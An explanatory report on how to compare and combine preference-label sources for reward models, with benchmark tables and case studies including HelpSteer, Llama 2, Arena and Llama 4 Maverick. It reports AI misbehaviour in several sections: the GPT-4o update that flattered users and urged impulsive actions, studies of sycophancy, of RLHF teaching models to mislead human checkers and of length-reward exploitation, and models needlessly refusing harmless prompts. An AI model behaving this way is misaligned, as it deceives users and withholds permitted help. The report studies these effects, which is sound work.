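To find out whether a vendor or a crowd supplies better labels before paying for more, a developer can train a reward model on each source's data and see which model predicts good answers more accurately. Developers have published several such comparisons, but in most of them, the prompts, the answers or the training method differed along with the people who judged.

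### What a fair test holds constant

In a fair test, a vendor's annotators and crowd workers would judge the same pairs of answers to the same prompts. The developer would train two reward models from the same base model, with the same number of labels and the same settings. The vendor could still train its annotators and review their work, since that is part of what the buyer pays for. If one reward model outperformed the other by more than chance would explain, the difference would be due to the labels.

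Comparing sources with equal numbers of labels favors the more expensive one. Suppose a vendor label costs $10 and is wrong 10% of the time, while a crowd label costs $2 and is wrong 25% of the time, with all errors random. One vendor label is then worth about 2.6 crowd labels by the formula of Chowdhury and colleagues, but the same money buys five. The vendor's labels would produce the better reward model if both sources supplied the same number, but the crowd's would if both had the same budget, so the developer should run the test both ways.

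MultiPref, the dataset with four judgments on each of about 10,000 pairs, has much of what such a test needs. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that two judgments per pair come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowd workers. A developer could train one reward model on the expert labels and another on the crowd labels, though this would test the effect of expertise rather than of a vendor's management.

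The dataset is also a little small for this comparison. *ResponseRank* set aside 2,000 pairs for testing and ignored ties, which made up about 26% of the annotations. If that leaves roughly 1,500 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small difference.

Annotators' expertise may matter. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models often already judge better than non-expert raters, so only the best annotations can improve them further. It also says that a reward model should reflect its intended audience, which can be very broad. A small team of experts might spot more errors than a crowd but have tastes that this audience doesn't share.

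### Four datasets on one base model

In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, separately on HelpSteer2 and three older datasets. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. Its overall score is the average of its scores in the four categories.

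| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 88.8 |
| OpenAssistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 | 79.1 |
| Anthropic's crowd-worker data | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| First HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 66.1 |

HelpSteer2 produced the best reward model overall by a wide margin, though that model tied for last on ordinary chat. Nearly all of its lead over the OpenAssistant model came from hard chat and safety. Wang and colleagues expected the strong result on hard chat because HelpSteer2's annotators mostly had to tell good answers from excellent ones. They did not expect the gains in safety and reasoning, which the dataset doesn't focus on.

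Hiring a vendor cannot by itself explain HelpSteer2's lead, because the first HelpSteer also came through a vendor and finished last. The first HelpSteer had about as many prompts as HelpSteer2 and four answers to each instead of two, but it had only one annotation per answer, and its prompts covered a narrow range of business tasks. The 22.7-point gap between the two HelpSteer datasets is larger than HelpSteer2's lead over either the volunteers or the crowd workers.

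Several other things differed too:

| Dataset | Released | Who judged | Who wrote most of the answers | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Vendor's annotators | Several newer models | 2 |
| First HelpSteer | 2023 | Vendor's annotators | One NVIDIA model | 2 |
| OpenAssistant | 2023 | Volunteers | People | 1 |
| Anthropic's data | 2022 | Crowd workers | Early Anthropic models | 1 |

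The age of the answers probably matters a lot, because newer models make different mistakes. The average answer also grew from 497 characters in the first HelpSteer to 1,493 in HelpSteer2. If NVIDIA had paid the HelpSteer2 annotators to judge the old answers, the resulting reward model might have performed much worse.

The training objective may also have helped. Instead of learning which answer won, the HelpSteer2 reward model learned to predict the annotators' five ratings, with

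loss = average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

Wang and colleagues argue that these five ratings give the model more information than a simple choice. Because the model predicts verbosity separately, it can also learn that a long answer is not necessarily helpful. Anthropic's data contain choices instead of ratings, so the reward model trained on them cannot have learned from the same targets. But the first HelpSteer also had the five ratings, so the objective does not explain why it came last.

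NVIDIA also tried five learning rates, which control how far each training step changes the model. It then used the HelpSteer2 settings for the other three datasets, which might have produced better models with settings tuned for them. For later training, it combined three of the predicted ratings into one score, using the weights that best separated better answers from worse ones in RewardBench. If it used similar weights to calculate the RewardBench results, HelpSteer2's score is somewhat inflated.

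RewardBench also has an optional category built from older preference datasets. On this category, the reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored lowest of the four, at 66.5, and the one trained on Anthropic's data scored highest, at 68.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that models do better here if they were trained on the matching training data. The ranking of the four datasets therefore depends partly on whose judgments the test uses.

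### One source's reward model on another's labels

Meta saw the same effect on a larger scale when it tested reward models for Llama 2. The table shows how often each model's rankings matched people's choices in five test sets. SteamSHP-XL is a reward model trained largely on votes from online forums, which also supplied the last test set.

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness | Forum votes |
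|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's, for helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 80.0% |
| Meta's, for safety | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% | 65.2% |
| OpenAssistant's | 53.8% | 53.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 34.2% | 75.7% |

OpenAssistant's reward model agreed with 67.7% of Anthropic's helpfulness labels but only 53.8% of Meta's, which is little better than guessing. A developer who saw only the result on Meta's labels might conclude that the volunteers' data were worthless.

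Part of the 13.9-point drop isn't specific to OpenAssistant, since Meta's own helpfulness model also did 8.8 points worse on Meta's labels than on Anthropic's, presumably because Meta's test included so many near-ties. The remaining 5 points or so could reflect unfamiliar prompts, answers or instructions. This estimate is rough because OpenAssistant's reward model was much smaller than Meta's. Any training on Anthropic's public data would also have given OpenAssistant's model an advantage on Anthropic's test.

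The effect is clearer with SteamSHP-XL, which matched 75.7% of the forum votes but only 34.2% of Anthropic's harmlessness labels. Reversing its choices would have matched more of the harmlessness labels. Forum users probably reward answers that tell them what they asked for, while annotators judging harmlessness may prefer a refusal.

Even labels that one company commissioned for the same project can conflict. Meta's safety reward model agreed with Meta's helpfulness labels only 56.2% of the time. GPT-4, which had no special training on Meta's labels, agreed with the helpfulness labels 58.6% of the time.

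To compare two data sources fairly, a developer should test the reward model trained on each one against held-out labels from both. Each model will probably do best on labels from its own source, which would not show that either source is better. A third test set, labeled by the product's intended users, would be more informative.

### HelpSteer3-Preference and the choice of benchmark

By 2025, NVIDIA considered RewardBench out of date. The best models scored above 95%, which left little room for improvement, and some questions contained clues to the better answer. In the mathematics questions, for example, the better answer put its result in a box and the worse one put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could score well by learning the format. GPT-4 had also labeled the better answer for some of the hard chat prompts, which favored reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.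 This bias should not have affected the HelpSteer2 comparison much, since people had labeled all four datasets.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues switched to two newer benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench takes a correct answer from a strong model and inserts an error, sometimes by changing a single word. It also varies length and formatting, so that in the hard version the wrong answer is longer or more neatly laid out. JudgeBench tests whether a reward model can pick the correct one of two answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

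The comparison was fairer than the one for HelpSteer2 because every model in the table started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, trained for one pass with the same type of loss, and had its learning rate chosen from the same three options. HelpSteer2-Preference, INF-ORM-Preference and Skywork-Preference are earlier public datasets.

| Training data | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard version | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
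| HelpSteer3: multilingual | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3: general, STEM and code | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3: everything | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3: STEM only | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3: general only | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| HelpSteer3: code only | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| INF-ORM-Preference | 76.3% | 64.5% | 66.9% |
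| Skywork-Preference | 73.6% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

NVIDIA's headline scores, 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, come from two different models, each trained on part of the dataset. They are about 10 points above the best results the benchmarks' creators had reported. The model trained on the full dataset scored only 1.2 points higher on RM-Bench and 0.3 points higher on JudgeBench than the model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, although it had more than four times as many comparisons.

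Much of the reported gain on RM-Bench seems to come from the base model. NVIDIA's earlier reward model, trained on HelpSteer2-Preference and built on the previous version of Llama, scored 70.7%. A model trained on the same dataset but built on the newer version scored 77.3%, a gain of 6.6 points without new labels, though the training method may have changed as well.

The model trained on multilingual data did so well on RM-Bench largely because it learned less of a preference for long answers. When both answers were short, the multilingual and English models chose correctly 84.7% and 84.6% of the time. When only the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 78.3% for the multilingual model and 59.8% for the English one. The training data explain this reasonably well, since preferred answers were only 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual data, compared with 8.7% for general prompts,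 10.6% for STEM and 19.4% for code.

Translated's annotators labeled the multilingual data and Scale AI's labeled the rest, but the languages, prompts and amount of data also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vendor. The shorter multilingual answers may also have left less room for differences in length.

Training only on code produced surprisingly poor results on code. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the code-only model scored 54.8% and the English model 66.7%. The published coding scores are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests that there are only 42 questions and that the two models differ by five. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that both benchmarks score code only on correctness, while NVIDIA had told its annotators to consider comments and coding style as well. Those labels might be more useful to a company whose programmers have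 to maintain the code than the benchmark scores suggest.

The best training data also depended on the type of reward model. When NVIDIA trained generative reward models, which write an assessment before scoring, training on the full dataset gave the best JudgeBench score, 75.1%. The standard reward model had scored almost 5 points lower when trained on the full dataset than when trained on only the English part. Wang and colleagues think the generative models were better at adapting to the dataset's different parts.

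### From a better reward model to a better policy

Developers usually want a better policy, and a more accurate reward model does not always produce one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Most were unreleased prompts from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. In five of the six categories, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

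The team first tested 113 reward models with *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They used 16 answers per prompt, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. An earlier benchmark paper, *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that reward models with higher scores gave larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics, though it used only one language model to write the answers.

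The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Very weak reward models led to worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, about level with a DPO model that averaged 60.3 on the same tests.

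Two kinds of mismatch mattered more. Policies did much worse when their reward model came from a different line of models, even if that reward model had a top benchmark score. They also did worse when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. A developer that buys excellent labels on prompts unlike those it uses in reinforcement learning could end up with a worse policy than the reward model's benchmark score suggests. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

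*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) even reported a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among top reward models. In the HelpSteer2 comparison, NVIDIA trained policies with the HelpSteer2 reward model but not with the other three, so it is unclear how much of the 22.7-point range would have carried over to RLHF results.

NVIDIA's next project shows that a benchmark can be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with three of the reward models and tested the resulting policies on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

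| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| English (general, STEM and code) | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The reward model that scored highest on RM-Bench produced the smallest improvement, and the one with the lowest scores on both benchmarks produced the second largest. However, the policies' training differed. NVIDIA used 430 training steps with the English reward model, 90 with the multilingual one and 100 with the older one, and trained each policy on the prompts from its own reward model's dataset.

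The English policy's answers to the Arena Hard prompts were also 3.4 times as long as the starting policy's. Some readers may have found the extra explanation useful, but an automated judge may have rewarded length itself. If so, the weakness that RM-Bench detected in the English reward model helped its policy win.

A developer that runs the fair test should therefore also train a policy with each reward model. Both reward models should come from the same model lineage as the policies, and both policies should be trained on the same prompts for the same number of steps. People from the target audience could then compare the two policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote each one. The developer should also report how often each policy wins when the two answers are about the same length.

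## How the data source shows in the behaviour of trained models

A data source can affect a model through its prompts, which determine the tasks the model trains on, and its labels, which determine the kinds of answer the model learns to give. Few experiments change one while holding the other fixed, so their effects are hard to separate. The two best-known failures, those of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o, are even harder to interpret because outsiders know about them mainly from company statements.

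### Training on Arena conversations

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of the data mix by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, languages, mathematics and code. Each run used about 166,000 examples, in 1,300 steps of 128.

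The three models then answered the 500 prompts in Arena Hard, and GPT-4o judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects.

| Share of examples from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

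The first 30% of Arena examples added 19.2 percentage points, and another 40% added 7.2. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit without making Arena examples the majority of its dataset.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains on Arena do not carry over to other tasks. The MMLU scores are weak evidence for this. They fell slightly but not steadily, and with one run per mix, the small differences may be due to chance. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge, which a model acquires before fine-tuning. A test on conversations from another product would have shown more clearly whether the Arena examples helped only on Arena's kind of prompt.

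The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it tests the data mix but provides little evidence about training on votes. The answers in the two collections presumably also differed in style, and GPT-4o may have favoured one style. Prompts repeated between training and test could also have helped.

Singh and colleagues describe the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. In its reply, Arena objected that this figure comes from a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human labels, so it cannot support a claim about Arena itself. The objection is fair if the 112% is read as a gain in votes. Singh and colleagues chose this prompt set, Arena Hard, because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation could weaken once developers train on Arena examples, because a model might learn to score well with the AI judge without pleasing visitors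 as much.

Still, Arena Hard's prompts come from Arena visitors, so such a large improvement on them would probably carry over at least partly to votes by humans. A blind vote among the three models would show whether it does.

Developers can also use Arena's prompts without training on them. Singh and colleagues point out that a company could study the prompts' topics to decide how to weight its other data, or use a small sample to generate similar synthetic examples. Companies that serve their models to Arena through their own systems see every prompt sent to those models. Companies whose models run elsewhere are often limited to public data or can request 20% of the conversations involving their models.

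### What Arena's voters reward

Visitors to Arena respond to how an answer is written as well as to what it contains. When LMSYS (2024) adjusted the rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Arena later extended this adjustment to emojis and tone. It used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, including very negative answers, which beat them 54% of the time. Arena thinks the very negative answers' wins reflect visitors who ask a chatbot to "roast" them.

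A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on Arena's scale. Because the analysis is observational, it doesn't show that cheerfulness itself adds 100 points. The more cheerful models may also have been better. However, positive tone still had a strong effect in Arena's statistical model, which estimates each chatbot's strength separately.

Voters also differ in the style they want. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper, used Arena comparisons to estimate how tastes vary with the prompt and found that they differ mainly over style, including readability, length, tone and formatting. This may partly reflect the task. A programmer who wants one command has little use for headings, while someone planning a trip may welcome them. A reward model that learned only the average taste would push a policy toward the same style for both.

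### From labels to a policy

Votes and labels show what people chose, but a reward model may exaggerate a preference in them or fail to learn it, so experiments that train on the labels are more informative.

Length bias is the clearest example of a trait passing from preference data to a trained policy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public datasets: one of judgments by contractors working for OpenAI, one of votes from the Stack Exchange question sites, and one of AI labels. In each case, much of the increase in reward during reinforcement learning came from longer answers. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, the policy still made most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had produced. These results are strong evidence that length bias is not unique to crowds, at least in datasets of this age.

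*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how reward models and AI judges respond to five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Given pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, the models favored the version that exaggerated it more than 60% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in about 40% of cases. The five features had a slight negative correlation with human labels (−0.12 on average) but a moderate positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36).

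Reward models can learn to favour features that people, on balance, slightly dislike, as well as those most annotators like. Further training on invented pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. These results cover only the models that do the judging and do not show how a policy trained on them would behave.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied models' tendency to agree with the user in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers differed in each of about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's crowd-worker data on helpfulness. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a worker had chosen.

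When comparing responses to common misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model preferred a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the persuasive answer almost half the time. This suggests that part of the problem is unhelpful corrections, which is useful to know when writing annotation instructions.

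Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, but others did not. The model was also sycophantic before that stage. Human preferences were therefore probably one cause of the behavior, but not the only one.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (5 April 2025) reported an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The downloadable Maverick was a different version.

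Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. It said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said it would add the public version and change its rules. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimized version and that the company experiments with many kinds of versions.

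These statements show that Meta entered a specially tuned model, but not that it trained on Arena votes. In its announcement, Meta outlines how it trained the Llama 4 models, with light supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning and light DPO, but does not explain how the experimental one differed. Meta could have used Arena votes, judgments from its own annotators or some automatic reward for a friendly style.

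Outsiders could see the result in the published battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental model consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth under style control, and was also among the models that dropped when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis.

The public version did much worse, ranking below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The article quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. Adjusting for style led to a drop of three places, but the two versions were about thirty places apart, which suggests that length and formatting were not the whole difference. Ranks are a crude measure, though, since many models can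 have nearly the same score.

Meta's Arena results were a misleading guide to the model that developers could download, because Meta had not released the model behind them. *Llama 4*, a commentary in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, called the results "fake" for this reason. That seems too strong, as people did vote for the model's answers.

### Choosing a model by its votes

A developer can also let a crowd shape its model without training on any votes, by submitting many variants to a voting site and releasing the one that scores highest. Singh and colleagues found 27 private Meta models on Arena's main leaderboard in the months before the Llama 4 release, although this does not show how Meta chose the experimental Maverick.

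Suppose a developer tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The paper's formula gives each score a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone. The table shows how far above the average variant the top scorer would be.

| How much the variants really differ | Average lead of the top scorer | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 14 points | 0 | 14 |
| Standard deviation of 20 points | 47 points | 43 | 4 |

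In its reply, Arena estimates the effect of luck at around 11 points for the same number of tests and votes, and says this effect fades as new votes arrive. Arena also says that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good.

The second row supports Arena on the statistics, but "better" here means better at winning Arena votes. If the variants differ mainly in how cheerful they are, most of those 43 points could come from choosing the most cheerful one. More votes would not shrink the gain, because the new voters would share the same taste.

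### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

OpenAI had a problem in the same month that involved feedback from users of its own product. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gave a fuller and more cautious account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

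One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

A new reward can do this even if the old one has not changed. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and training combines two scores for each answer.

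| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Combined, weighted 80/20 | Combined, weighted 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the plan's main flaw | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The primary reward is still higher for the honest answer in both cases. Once the primary reward makes up less than about 64% of the total, training favors praise.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to release the update.

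The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences, which are much the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the update. If people click thumbs-up on flattery during training, they will probably do so in the trial too.

News reports sometimes stated the cause of the sycophancy more firmly than OpenAI did. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI attributed it to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also says testers had been told to focus on tone and style, whereas OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about these. Neither of OpenAI's posts compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed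 remains unknown.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* studies heart reactions and offers more direct evidence about product feedback. Training for hearts increased them by up to 28% in live tests, but it also led the policy to exploit the reward. Ordinary users supplied the clicks in both cases, which makes OpenAI's explanation more believable but doesn't confirm it.

OpenAI has said it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy before release and treat it as a reason to block a launch. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a click, but it may not be enough, because people can remain satisfied for months with a chatbot that agrees with them.

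### Instructions that teach hedging and refusal

Written instructions can steer a vendor's annotators away from some of these habits but can also introduce others. InstructGPT sometimes answered a simple question by saying that there was no single answer and listing several, even when the context made one answer fairly clear. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because their instructions told labelers to reward humility about what the model knows, in which case labelers who followed the instructions carefully would have made the problem worse.

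*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. The paper attributes this to crowd workers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests.

For the comparisons in *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. Models trained only to be helpful then scored closer on harmlessness to the earlier, evasive assistant than they had before. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues thought the new instruction had probably lowered the evasive assistant's score. A sentence in the guidelines can thus change whether the same kind of worker rewards or punishes a refusal, although this was not a controlled test of that sentence.

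Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained versions of Llama 2 on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 commissioned safety examples. The more safety data they used, the more often the model refused harmless requests. It rarely refused ordinary prompts (about 0.05%), but it refused much more often when a harmless prompt sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", a kind of candy.

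Meta's average helpfulness scores stayed about the same throughout, so a developer that looked only at the average would have missed the needless refusals. To catch them, developers need a separate set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, and should ask annotators to judge some of these too.

### Confident mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators to look for errors in answers written in more or less assertive styles. The annotators noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

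In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers from before and after RLHF were correct. The training made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming problems.

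This should worry a developer that pays for preference data by the task. An annotator with three minutes and a long document may have to trust the more confidently worded answer. Expertise helps only if the annotator also has time to check. The Skywork results suggest that search tools and AI assistance can make a large difference.

### Who the annotators are

Careful annotators can still give a model the outlook of a narrow group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer than its base models to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The team noted that these groups partly matched InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly young and had often been to college. But OpenAI also changed much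 else between the two kinds of model, so the match only suggests that the labelers caused the shift.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings from different groups of people and found that the models behaved differently. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged AI answers on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27.9% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did.

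Keeping disagreements between raters when combining their ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than taking the majority view. A developer that recruits a varied group of raters but trains only on majority labels may therefore lose much of the benefit of that variety.

Differences between groups do not appear in every task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Across about 23,000 judgments, people of different nationalities, ages and genders chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular scenarios, and the study used the judgments to evaluate models, not to train separate ones. Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt that a more varied workforce will always change the result.

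Before paying for a broader pool of annotators, a developer could compare its vendor's annotators with a sample of its intended users, the same way it would compare two vendors. If the two groups' choices differ mostly on safety and tone, for example, the developer could recruit more widely for those prompts and keep the existing team for code.

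## Combining vendor, crowd and AI labels in one dataset

Vendors' annotators, crowds and AI judges differ in cost and in the mistakes they make, so a developer can use each for the work it suits. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies that train the latest models knows their balance of human and AI preference data. The public evidence therefore comes from research papers and a few companies' reports.

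### Four combinations

| Combination | What it is for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd prompts with vendor labels | Having trained annotators judge real requests | Annotators have to guess what the prompt's author wanted |
| Crowd votes checked against a vendor sample | Finding the weak parts of a large, cheap dataset | The vendor's labels may be the wrong ones |
| Open datasets until commissioned data arrive | Training a first reward model without waiting | Old answers and other people's instructions stay in the mix |
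| AI labels with people on the hard cases | Making a small human budget go further | The AI may be wrong on cases that look easy |

NVIDIA used the first combination for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and Meta used the third for Llama 2. Hu and colleagues also recommend the third. Their own procedure is AI filtering followed by human review. They say it is slow and suggest saving it for later rounds and specialized subjects.

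### Llama 2's mixing recipes

Meta had about 1.4 million comparisons of its own and 1.5 million from open datasets. It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and Touvron and colleagues settled on a different mix for each after many experiments:

- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus "equal parts" of the remaining data from Meta's safety set and the open datasets. This could mean that the added data matched the helpfulness data in size, or that the two added parts matched each other.
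- For the safety model, 90% of the mix was Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data. The other 10% was helpfulness data from Meta and the open datasets.

The 10% of helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs of safe answers, which made up 47% of Meta's safety data. This is presumably because annotators comparing two safe answers chose the more helpful one.

Touvron and colleagues saw no *negative transfer* from the open datasets, meaning that adding them did not seem to make the reward models worse at judging Llama 2's answers. But they give no scores for models trained without the open data, so it is hard to tell whether the data helped, or whether they would have noticed a small harm. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 results, adding data sometimes made the reward model worse, which is a reason for caution.

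For supervised fine-tuning, Meta instead set aside millions of third-party example answers and got notably better results with a much smaller set, eventually 27,540, from its own vendors. One possible reason for the difference is that a model copies example answers directly, while a reward model only has to learn which of two answers is better.

Open data can also shift the prompt mix. More than a million of the open comparisons came from Stack Exchange, where the average prompt had 200 tokens, compared with 31 in Meta's data. If Meta sampled evenly across all the open comparisons, Stack Exchange supplied about 69% of the open data in the mix. A developer can cap the share from each source, and can train once without a source to see whether including it helps.

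### Sending the hard cases to people

Most projects that mix AI and human labels have an AI label everything and send the items with low confidence scores to people, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026). An early example, *CoAnnotating* (2023), estimated that ChatGPT could do about a third of the work of sorting news stories by topic without lowering quality. Miranda, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to preference data in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), using a system that learns whether to send each comparison to a person or an AI. The human and AI labels then train the policy together.

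Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a study from Microsoft, use a reward model to find the hard cases:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. The team sorts the pairs by how far the answer GPT-4o chose outscores the other one.
3. Where the chosen answer is far ahead, the team trusts the label. Where it is far behind, the team reverses the label without asking anyone. People start with the pairs next to the reversed ones.
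4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more influence, and on the more trustworthy AI labels. The team then repeats the process from step 2.

Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. Humans labeled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's crowd-worker data and 7% of those in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. These labels covered 24% and 28% of the pairs in the sampled quarters.

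The table shows how often models trained with DPO on each set of labels beat the starting model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Labels | Anthropic's data | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
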